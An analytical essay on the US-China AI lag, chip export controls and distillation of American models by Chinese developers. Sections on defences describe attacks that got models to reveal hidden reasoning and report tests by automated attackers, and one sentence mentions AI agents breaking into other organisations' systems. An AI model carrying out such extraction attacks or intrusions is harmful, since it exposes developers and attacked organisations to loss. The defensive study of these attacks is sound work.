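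Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses, and wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. But its defences against distillation may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue, so it evidently thinks the problem is real. American developers in general have a reason to attribute Kimi's success to copying, because their high valuations depend on investors believing that rivals can't match them cheaply. Chinese developers have the opposite incentive, to credit their own engineers.

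Other writers have a non-commercial stake. ChinaTalk's author argues that America could slow its AI development without losing the lead, and tilmanr and Schaeffer want American companies to slow down even without an agreement with China. A large M makes a slowdown look safer, because Chinese progress would slow too.

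## Can chip restrictions keep a rival one step behind?

A lag of 6.5 months stays constant only if the compute ratio (R), the copying gain (M) and the pace of the frontier do too. In IFP's figures, R is 16, M is 4 and the leader's effective compute grows 13-fold a year. From that base, doubling R to 32 lengthens the lag to about 9.75 months. Halving M to 2 has the same effect, because either change widens the gap that remains after copying from fourfold to eightfold. Making both changes would lengthen the lag to 13 months.

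The lag depends on the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, so the follower needs more chips every year to keep the lag from growing. If the follower's compute stopped growing while the leader's grew fivefold a year, the lag would lengthen by about 7.5 months each year. If the follower's compute grew sixfold a year instead, the lag would shrink by almost a month each year. Controls that hold the growth of Chinese compute to the American rate would keep the lag of Chinese developers constant.

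### The limits of copying

M falls to 1 as the follower catches up. After that, any further progress has to come from the follower's own research.

Copying a model also takes at least the three months or so that Epoch AI allows for a training run. If the leader had held its model back for two months before release, as ChinaTalk assumes, the follower would be at least five months behind. Skills that need only further training of an existing model can be copied faster. For example, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1-Lite-Preview two months after o1-preview came out. A follower can also shorten the lag by starting work before the leader's release.

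The formula can include this limit. Suppose copying recovers 65% of whatever part of the lag exceeds three months, a share chosen to reproduce the base case:

| R | Lag without copying | Lag with copying | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 months | 3.1 months | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6.5 months | 4.2 months | 1.6 |
| 8 | 9.7 months | 5.4 months | 2.5 |
| 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 4.0 |
| 32 | 16.2 months | 7.6 months | 6.3 |

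Doubling R from 16 to 32 now adds only about one month to the lag instead of more than three, because a follower that falls further behind has more to copy. The 65% is fitted to a single observation, so the exact figures mean little. But if M rises with the lag, chip restrictions alone will achieve less than they would if M were fixed, and they will achieve much more if copying also gets harder.

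### What could shorten the lag

China can't yet make enough chips to bring R down by itself. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Memory is another bottleneck. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs at most 2 quadrillion operations a second, compared with at least 35 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200.

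Using chip counts from 2024, the AI Futures Project forecast that China would make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stayed mediocre. Strict controls that also covered equipment and components could delay this to the late 2030s.

China could shorten its lag sooner by pooling the chips it has. The AI Futures Project imagined a single Chinese project with 10% of the world's AI compute, while the largest American project had 15 to 20%. The American project would then have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute (R), which at 13-fold growth a year means a lag of two to three months without any copying.

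An original breakthrough would help too. A method that tripled what a Chinese developer got from each chip would be worth about five months, until American developers learned it. AI Futures Project doubts that China's large supply of researchers makes such a breakthrough likely. In its model, a thousandfold increase in top research talent speeds progress only 25-fold, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. The project therefore dismisses the two- to fourfold talent advantage it grants China for the sake of argument. But if the same relation held for small increases, that advantage would make research 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast.

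### What could lengthen it

The leader's chips may become more valuable as AI systems do more of the research. Anthropic argues that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better methods, and that this feedback will strengthen as models help to build their successors. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) roughly estimates that a leading American developer has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this could make its research 1.9 times as fast. If the Chinese developer improved its methods threefold a year, the American one would improve its methods eightfold. The gap would widen 2.7-fold each year unless the Chinese developer copied the new methods.

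Parrack's ratio compares one developer with another and is far below IFP's 16. If growth is 13-fold a year, a ratio of 3.5 means that a follower that copied nothing would be nearly six months behind.

Chips also limit how many copies of a model a country can run. Parrack puts the American advantage in total compute at nine to one, so with equally good models the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for everything else. If four American developers each matched it separately, the United States would still have 14 times as much left. Comparisons of the two countries' best models don't show this advantage.

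Leaders can also keep their best models internal, which leaves followers less to learn from. Comparisons based on release dates would then understate their lead.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese developers rent many of their American chips, and until recently the law on this was unclear. In October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) banned exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule didn't state whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, as data centres there served Chinese customers.

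The US loosened its policy on direct sales in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the bureau reviews applications to export certain chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, in order to protect Chinese chipmakers.

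BIS tightened its policy on renting chips. In an announcement dated 15 November, BIS (2026) said a new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

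The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the rule's main provisions. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it gives a company based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that share work count as one. The rule can also cover already installed chips if their owner starts renting them to such a company. Most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the customer is, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a narrower exception.

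The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing speed, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100s. That many chips could complete DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months instead of two. They would be useful for experiments but far too few to train a current frontier model. According to The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), the rule also exempts some commercial recommender systems, which choose what users of online shops and social media see, unless they include generative models.

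The rule may be open to a legal challenge. BIS now says that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover the sale of computing capacity, and had supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed them. WilmerHale also sees a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule, because BIS's announcement describes it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

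### Delays at Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek

The reported delays to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4 are the first evidence of how Chinese developers might cope. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* carries the original Reuters report of 26 November, which relies on unnamed sources. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source said that better defences against distillation had partly caused the delay, and that the new rule could prolong it.

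The rule can't explain much of the delay so far. It had been in force for only a week, and data centres that already served Chinese customers had 90 days to get a licence. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 and says BIS will decide licence applications case by case. Until then, most claims about the effects on existing rentals are forecasts.

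Moonshot has reportedly already dropped a new $150 million agreement to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers. A person who knows its operations said that capacity in China couldn't make up for losing all its foreign compute.

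If Moonshot's major releases then came a year apart instead of every six months, the average lag would rise even if each new model was no further behind at release. Suppose Moonshot were the only Chinese developer and its models were always 5 months behind at release. The average lag would be 8 months with a release every 6 months and 11 months with one a year. Releases by other Chinese developers would reduce the difference.

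There is less evidence about DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware cites a report by The Information that hidden chains of thought have become a problem for the company, but mentions no delayed model. DeepSeek is also moving its software to Huawei's chips, which should make it less vulnerable to the new rule. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on data centres abroad, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei.

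Developers are also looking for substitutes. The Business Times' sources say Moonshot has tried to rent more chips in Europe, plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and has begun distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to copy. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 with 750 billion parameters and claims that a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large.

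How much R rises will depend on enforcement. If rented chips supply half of Chinese developers' compute and the developers lose access to all of them, R will double. Smuggled chips could replace some of the rented ones. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, nearly 17 times the value of Moonshot's abandoned deal. But enforcement can reduce smuggling. After the US government threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours.

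Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that American defences against distillation would first slow updates to existing models, while American limits on renting would hinder the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. He expects the gap to widen in the near term, but thinks the change could eventually make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Triolo calls 2027 a "critical year" for finding out whether Huawei-based systems can sustain long training runs.

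### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper describes two possible outcomes. In the first, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops large-scale distillation, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, with the lead growing. In the second, the US government leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models stay within a few months of American ones, and China makes up for the difference by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad.

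The lower end of Anthropic's range is consistent with the base case if copying almost completely stops. With R at 16 and M at 1, the lag is 13 months. Anthropic also cites a study that puts the American advantage at about 11 times if the United States tightens its restrictions, which would mean a lag of 11 months.

A lag of 24 months is much harder to reach, because at 13-fold annual growth it would take a 169-fold gap in effective compute. Even if the compute gap eventually grew to match the 50-fold gap in production and no one copied anything, the lag would be only 18 months. A 24-month lag therefore seems to also require American developers' methods to improve faster than their rivals', which Anthropic expects as AI systems do more research. That is possible, but nobody has yet seen it happen between the two countries.

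Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends. Its paper came out before the November rule, which addresses one of the loopholes the company wanted closed.

### Would a slower leader lose its lead?

After AI agents repeatedly broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, several technology leaders called for slower development. The usual objection is that China would carry on and take the lead.

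A pause is safer for the leader if followers depend heavily on copying. Suppose American developers stopped completely while Chinese developers' own effective compute kept growing at its usual rate. In the base case, Chinese models would reach the American level after 6.5 months. They would then have nothing left to copy, and wouldn't move ahead until about 13 months after the stop, when Chinese developers had enough effective compute to reach that level unaided. If copying gave no gain (M = 1), Chinese models would also catch up after 6.5 months, but could then move ahead without a delay.

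ChinaTalk considers two milder policies. The first restricts what developers use for research, for example by limiting compute, and its author thinks this would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a developer that gives up half its chips loses much less than half of its models' capability, though its lead is more sensitive. In the base case, halving American compute would cut the lead in half, by 3.25 months. If M falls as the gap narrows, the lead would shrink by only about one month.

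The second policy makes developers test finished models for longer before releasing them. If Chinese developers gain six months by following American ones, and American developers delay releases by another six months, the followers lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or even widen, although customers would see a smaller difference between the products on sale. The argument is weaker for any skill that Chinese developers don't learn from American models.

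Parrack's argument, which he calls preliminary, relies more on chips than on copying. He uses "pacing" to mean running research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI widely. He argues that the delay might matter little, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Pacing would also give developers time to protect their models and methods from theft, and he thinks the lead is largely illusory without that protection. He suggests that the United States could use twice as much compute for research as China does and still extend its lead, while using the rest of its compute for safety, security and deployment.

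The formula gives a shorter lag. With R at 2, it would settle at about three months, half what it is now. The results differ because Parrack assumes compute sets the speed of research, so any advantage makes the lead grow every year, while in the formula a constant advantage produces a constant lead. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023 without falling steadily further back, which fits the formula better. But copying could have hidden a growing gap in research, so this doesn't rule out Parrack's view.

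A leader that slows down keeps its chips and can speed up again. This makes a temporary slowdown less risky than permanently losing compute, provided the leader can tell in time that its lead is shrinking.

### Imitation as a trap

Some people worry that copying harms the follower. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, compares the country's developers with Soviet chip engineers, whom officials told to copy an American chip exactly. In *Chip War*, the historian Chris Miller argues that this policy kept the Soviet Union permanently in second place. The newsletter connects this danger to Liang Wenfeng's warning about remaining a follower and to Zhang Yiming's decision to stop ByteDance's AI division from distilling other companies' models.

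Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, says that Chinese research has made models more efficient without developing their underlying principles, and that China must now work on the "intelligence ceiling". According to AI Under Heaven, competition pushes developers to copy instead, because copying is the fastest way to launch a product before a domestic rival and lets someone else risk scarce compute on an untried idea.

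ByteDance's ban on distillation is ambiguous evidence. The Information reported that the company wanted to avoid angering the White House, while LatePost's account stressed the limits of imitation. ByteDance had also prohibited distilling closed models since 2023, so the new ban may have changed less than it seemed to. If so, any later change in its position against rivals is a poor measure of what it lost by giving up distillation.

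On 1 August the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, defended distillation as a legitimate method that helps to keep AI open. AI Under Heaven suggests that officials may accept dependence now as a route to self-reliance later. One of its readers supported this view in a comment, arguing that China had also followed others cheaply in solar power and robotics before trying to overtake them.

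A follower that copies can still overtake the leader by spending what it saves on original research. Copying keeps it behind only if commercial pressure makes it spend the savings on more copying, or if its researchers lose the ability to choose their own problems. The methods DeepSeek and Moonshot have published suggest that neither has happened to the best Chinese developers.

### When a lead of months matters

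A lead of a few months is valuable if the leader uses it to do something lasting. Anthropic gives the example of Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. With early access, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used the same flaws to break into American systems. The length of the lead matters because defenders who need four months to fix their software can finish within a 6.5-month lead but not within a three-month one.

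Military uses could follow a similar pattern. Anthropic argues that a government could deploy a new capability, such as coordinating swarms of drones, within weeks. A lead of months would then be long enough to use in a conflict, though it would matter little if the rival caught up before any fighting began. A rival can also cancel out the lead by adopting AI faster, since an army that widely uses a slightly worse model may gain more than one still testing a better model.

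In research, the same lag could matter more if AI speeds up its own development. A 6.5-month lag now equals a fourfold gap in effective compute. If effective compute grew 169-fold a year instead of 13-fold, the same lag would equal a 16-fold gap. AI Futures Project expects a similar acceleration in 2027 and 2028, so it thinks small differences in the enforcement of chip controls could be decisive. If the acceleration came only in the 2030s, the project would expect China to be in a strong position, with far more chips of its own.

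A short lead matters much less when the danger is that a capability exists at all. 80,000 Hours warns that people should expect Chinese models to pose the same dangers as the most powerful American ones about six months later. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, six months would be useful only for preparing vaccines, screening orders for dangerous materials or agreeing on rules with other countries. Many Chinese developers also release their models' weights, which lets users remove any safeguards. In those cases, the lag is roughly the time everyone has to prepare before anyone with enough chips to run the model can use the capability.

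## Policies that make copying harder

Chip controls widen the compute gap between leader and follower (R). Other policies are meant to lower the copying gain (M) by blocking the ways followers learn from leaders. If R is 16 and M is 4, as the Institute for Progress figures imply, ending all copying would eventually lengthen the lag from 6.5 to 13 months.

The effect would take time to appear, because a follower keeps what it has already learned. Suppose all copying had stopped in October 2026. In the simple formula, Chinese models would stay at the same level for about 6.5 months, until their developers could have reached it with their own compute and methods. During that time the lag would grow by a month each month, reaching 13 months in about April 2027. Test scores from autumn 2026 are therefore too early to show whether new defences have worked.

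### Hiding the reasoning

A reasoning model's chain of thought is especially useful to a follower because it shows how the model reached its answer. OpenAI has shown customers only a summary since it released o1, but distillers found ways to make models reveal the full text. A weakness that allowed this was found in American models in August 2026, and Hindustan Times says Anthropic and OpenAI have moved to fix it.

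Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company limits how reasoning text can move between accounts, screens requests for attempts to extract it, and restricts persistent abusers through bans, usage caps and charges.

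The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, but they may still be collecting as many ordinary answers as before. Anthropic can presumably count only the extraction it recognises. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, the results come from internal evaluations, and Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

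A 90% cut could still leave distillers with a lot of data. Anthropic's September report described nearly 200 million exchanges. A tenth of that is about 20 million, more than the 16 million Anthropic complained about in February. Even a hundredth is about 2 million, more than twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train small models on R1's reasoning. A frontier model probably needs more and better examples than those small models did, but no one has published an estimate of how much such a cut would hurt a developer.

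OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes tests in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had written for an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) adds that OpenAI used six attacking models, and that the success rate of a second attack, aimed at reasoning for the current request, fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

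| | Average attempts per success, old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 1.9 | 500 |
| Reasoning from the current request | 4.4 | 111 |

A distiller would use whichever attack works better, so the attempts needed rise from about 2 to 111, or 60-fold, not 270-fold as one would conclude based on the first row alone. OpenAI ran both tests itself, and a real distiller might try something that its automated attackers didn't.

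### What customers can still see

A developer can't sell a programming model without showing customers the code it writes and, when it works as an agent, its tool calls, such as commands to open a file or run a test. Customers can see the tool calls because these often act on their own computers. The record of a session shows what the model looked at first, what it tried, and what it changed when a test failed. A follower can train on this record without seeing the model's reasoning, and can run the finished code to filter out examples that don't work.

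OpenAI tested how much a student model gains from seeing a stronger model's hidden reasoning. It trained two copies of the same student on the stronger model's work in programming and defensive security. One copy learned from the exact reasoning, and the other from what a customer would see: answers, summaries of the reasoning, and tool calls. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better. But OKdiario reports that after further training, it stayed ahead only when the students could use the most compute OpenAI tested, and the copy trained on visible material did better when they had less.

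OpenAI concludes that hiding a model's reasoning can limit the spread of hacking skills. The result supports this for users who can use a lot of compute per task, but it also suggests that a follower willing to do its own reinforcement learning may lose little on everyday work. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't stop a follower from using a rival's model to grade answers, because the follower needs only the grade.

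A developer can also alter its model's answers. Giving suspected distillers worse answers would spoil their training data, but if the suspicion was wrong, a paying customer would get bad code and might not notice. A watermark, a deliberate pattern in a model's choice of words, does less harm. It can't stop copying but may help prove it afterwards. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim in July that the government was finding American watermarks on many Chinese models. If he meant only that the models write in a similar style, the evidence of copying is weaker, because a model could learn that style from the large amount of text by American models now on the public web.

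### Finding the distillers

CNAS lists four kinds of clue a provider can use to detect distillation: what the requests ask for, who holds the account, where the connection comes from, and how the account behaves over time. Intermediaries can obscure the last three. Chinese resellers known as transfer stations sell access to American models through accounts bought or opened under other names, and they mix distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A reseller called CloseAI lists banned accounts among its normal business expenses.

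The requests still have to reach a model, so whoever runs the model can examine them. That isn't always the developer. Amazon sells access to Claude through its own cloud service and promises customers that it won't share their prompts or the answers with Claude's developer, Anthropic. Anthropic may therefore see little of any distillation there.

Bans probably work mainly by raising costs. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and Clubic reports that Anthropic has sometimes banned accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests it blocks. If a developer with OpenAI's new success rates did the same and charged 10 cents a request, a million pieces of hidden reasoning would cost a distiller about $11 million. That would be a serious but not impossible expense for MiniMax, which spent $141 million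 on R&D compute in a year.

Screening also affects honest customers. Anthropic says that its filter wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Suppose a provider receives a billion requests a day, 3 million of them from distillers (roughly Alibaba's reported peak). At that error rate, a filter that caught every distiller request could also block up to a million legitimate ones, about a quarter of all the requests it blocked. Some developers have also had to rewrite software that depended on how Claude previously handled reasoning. According to *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026), when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June with restrictions meant to keep Chinese developers out, Western researchers objected most fiercely, and the company made concessions.

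Identity checks don't stop a business with a genuine account from collecting its customers' conversations with an American model and selling them to a follower, which never has to contact the model's developer. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but bought conversations will remain hard to deal with.

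### How much revenue Anthropic gives up

All customers who broke Anthropic's rules together accounted for an estimated 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Press reports that these defences could cost Anthropic that share of its revenue misread the figure. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026) says the violations include unauthorised resale and use in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, such as Russia. It also cites the newspaper Vedomosti's estimate that these customers paid $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion.

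Distillation probably accounts for a small part of this. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At $10 per million tokens, five trillion would bring in $50 million, or 2 to 3% of Vedomosti's estimate. The full cost could be much higher, because the identity checks that catch distillers also catch resellers and people in unsupported countries, most of whom aren't training a rival model. Anthropic told investors that stricter enforcement could slow revenue growth, but didn't forecast the loss from distillation alone.

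### Is distillation theft?

American officials and companies often call unauthorized distillation theft, but existing law gives them limited support. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), reviews the legal options. Copyright is a poor fit because distillers don't copy a model's software and American copyright law doesn't treat an AI system as an author. Patents are also a poor fit because learning from a model's answers doesn't by itself mean using a patented method. Trade secret law requires the owner to take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, which is hard to claim for answers that anyone with an account can get. Sokhansanj thinks the case would be different if distillers obtained complete hidden reasoning. He saw no evidence of that in July, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since described attempts to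 extract it, so a trade secret claim may now be stronger.

Sokhansanj sees more promise in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Breaking a website's terms of service doesn't normally violate it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the act covers people who enter a part of a system that is closed to them, but not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. A distiller that returns under a false name after the provider has cut it off may be entering a system that is closed to it. A federal appeals court has upheld the convictions of people who entered other people's details to get records from a state website.

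The distinction between the method and the fraud also matters because distillation is common. Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to each other. Fedasiuk argues that the government couldn't enforce a ban on distillation, since any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He wants the government to punish Chinese developers for large-scale fraud instead.

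### The House bill and the threat of sanctions

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) would create penalties specifically for distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April. According to CNAS, the State Department would regularly assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible. An interagency committee would then have to decide whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The bill would also authorise sanctions that block a company's property and its dealings with Americans. It was still a proposal when Sokhansanj wrote about it in July.

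The day after the committee's vote, the White House's science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. The office promised to share information with American companies and hold the offenders accountable. The security agencies shared some of that information in their September advisory, which named six Chinese developers. Bessent had threatened sanctions on 21 July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The next day the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Claude Fable 5 without being caught. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, but over stolen Google files rather than distillation.

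The Entity List restricts exports, but when CNAS published its analysis in June, the Commerce Department didn't regard answering requests through a cloud service as exporting a controlled item. Listing Moonshot would have made American companies more cautious, but might not have prohibited them from selling it Claude's answers. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), would give Commerce clear authority over remote access. November's rule on rented chips restricts a follower's computing power but not its access to a rival's answers.

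CNAS also proposes that the president use emergency economic powers. The government would first sanction resellers and forbid American companies to serve the developers behind a distillation campaign, then impose full sanctions on the developers if they continued. Resellers are easy to replace, so full sanctions on developers would probably matter more. A developer that wants American investors, foreign customers and access to banks has a lot to lose, though one that sells mainly within China has less. Sokhansanj therefore expects sanctions to be more useful for punishing distillation than for stopping it.

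### Cooperation between American developers

A distiller can hide a campaign by dividing it among several providers. Suppose each provider investigates any pattern of requests that appears more than 1,000 times a day. A distiller that sends each of four providers 800 requests a day fitting one pattern would escape notice, although it sends 3,200 in total.

Providers could catch this by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from the requests. Identical requests produce identical hashes, but nobody can easily work out a request from its hash. Technology companies already use this method to find copies of terrorist material. CNAS suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have begun sharing information about distillation, could run a similar system. In June, xAI and the services that route customers' requests to many models still weren't members. Distillers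 can also change the hashes by rewording their requests, so providers would have to share other clues as well.

Legal doubts slow this cooperation. Competitors that exchange information about customers risk breaking antitrust law, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose. An existing law exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cybersecurity threats, but it may not cover distillers who abuse an ordinary service instead of breaking into a network, and Congress had extended the exemption only to 30 September 2026. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to clarify the rules, and Sokhansanj, who is much more sceptical of the threat, also supports a narrow antitrust exemption. OpenAI already shares signs of distillation with other developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model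 Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

### Protecting weights and methods

Distillation defences don't stop anyone from stealing the model itself. RAND defines five security levels for model weights by the attackers each should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional but opportunistic hackers, level 3 criminal groups and insiders, level 4 routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 those states' highest-priority operations. To reach the upper levels, a developer has to keep the weights on fewer machines, let fewer employees near them and closely control what leaves the network. These measures make research slower and less convenient.

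Large weights are slower to steal. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,040 gigabytes. If a thief can send out a megabyte a second unnoticed, copying the model takes 12 days, but if the developer's controls limit the thief to 10 kilobytes a second, it takes more than three years. Even at the slower speed, a thief could send out a 5-megabyte document describing how the developer trained the model in under ten minutes. An employee can also remember the main idea. Controls on weights therefore protect a finished model better than the knowledge of how to make the next one.

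A developer can protect its methods by publishing less. In the earlier example of a search among 20 approaches, a follower with good hints spends 13 units on its search and final run, while one that knows only that something works spends 20.5, or 58% more. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already disclose little about how they train their models, so they have less left to withhold. Secrecy may also delay followers only briefly. Yu and colleagues had worked around the details missing from R1's paper within about two months. A two-month delay is still useful, though, when the whole lag is six or seven months.

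Restrictions on university research would do more harm. American start-ups, public laboratories and students rely on published methods as much as Chinese developers do. If Chinese developers responded by publishing less, American developers would also lose access to work like GRPO, which they can now read without giving much in return.

### Controls on models

A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

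In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying. Until the government lifted the restrictions, the shutdown prevented anyone from distilling the models through the normal service, but it also blocked every other use.

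Restricting American open-weight models would do little to slow China's best developers, because Chinese open models are generally stronger than American ones. Some American officials and analysts instead want to keep Chinese models off American infrastructure. That could reduce the market for copied models, but it wouldn't prevent copying.

Open weights also weaken every defence against distillation, because only one Chinese developer has to get past it and release a model for the others to learn from. Suppose each of the six developers named in the September advisory has only a 20% chance of getting enough data from an American model. If their chances are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one succeeds. Those that failed would have to wait for its release, so the defences might delay them by some months but not stop them from getting the capability.

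### Costs for researchers and China's response

Academics and small companies often train their models on a larger model's answers because they can't afford to do everything from scratch. Sokhansanj cites Lambert's view that distillation is especially useful for small open models, and Kratsios himself has called legitimate distillation a vital part of creating them. If Congress gave developers ownership of their models' answers, it would restrict these academics and small companies as well as Moonshot. Fedasiuk warns that an industry in which nobody could distill would protect two or three leading companies and hurt everyone else. Frontier developers also trained their own models on other people's writing, which makes it harder for them to argue that nobody may train on their models' answers.

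Anthropic and OpenAI reply that the danger goes beyond lost business, because a copied model can have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Their main example is Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled hacking skills from American models while developing it, and US government testers judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking to date, according to The Tribune. The concern is serious, but the example doesn't show how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from distillation. Sokhansanj wants the government to measure that before Congress goes further. As a reason for doubt, he points out that DeepSeek is among China's best developers even though Anthropic had attributed few exchanges to it. Anthropic's September figures have since undercut that example. CNAS thinks the evidence is already sufficient and that waiting would let Chinese developers keep what they gain in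 the meantime.

Both sides support the cheaper measures, such as better detection and clearer rules on sharing information. They disagree mainly about sanctions and new property rights, where a mistake would be harder to undo.

China could retaliate. Martindale reports that its government warned in September of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic has told investors that Beijing might limit access to American models and applications. Anthropic has little to lose directly, since it doesn't sell Claude in China. American companies that build on Chinese open models, as Cursor does, could lose more, because Beijing could stop new models from being released abroad.

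Chinese developers may also become more independent. Hindustan Times suggests that American companies could regret cutting off rivals that would otherwise stay dependent on them. Suppose better defences cut M from 4 to 2, which lengthens the lag from 6.5 months to about 9.7. If Chinese developers respond by building training systems that make them 1.5 times as productive with their own chips, the lag falls to 7.8 months. They would still be further behind than before, but those systems would also help them train models that no American developer had built first.
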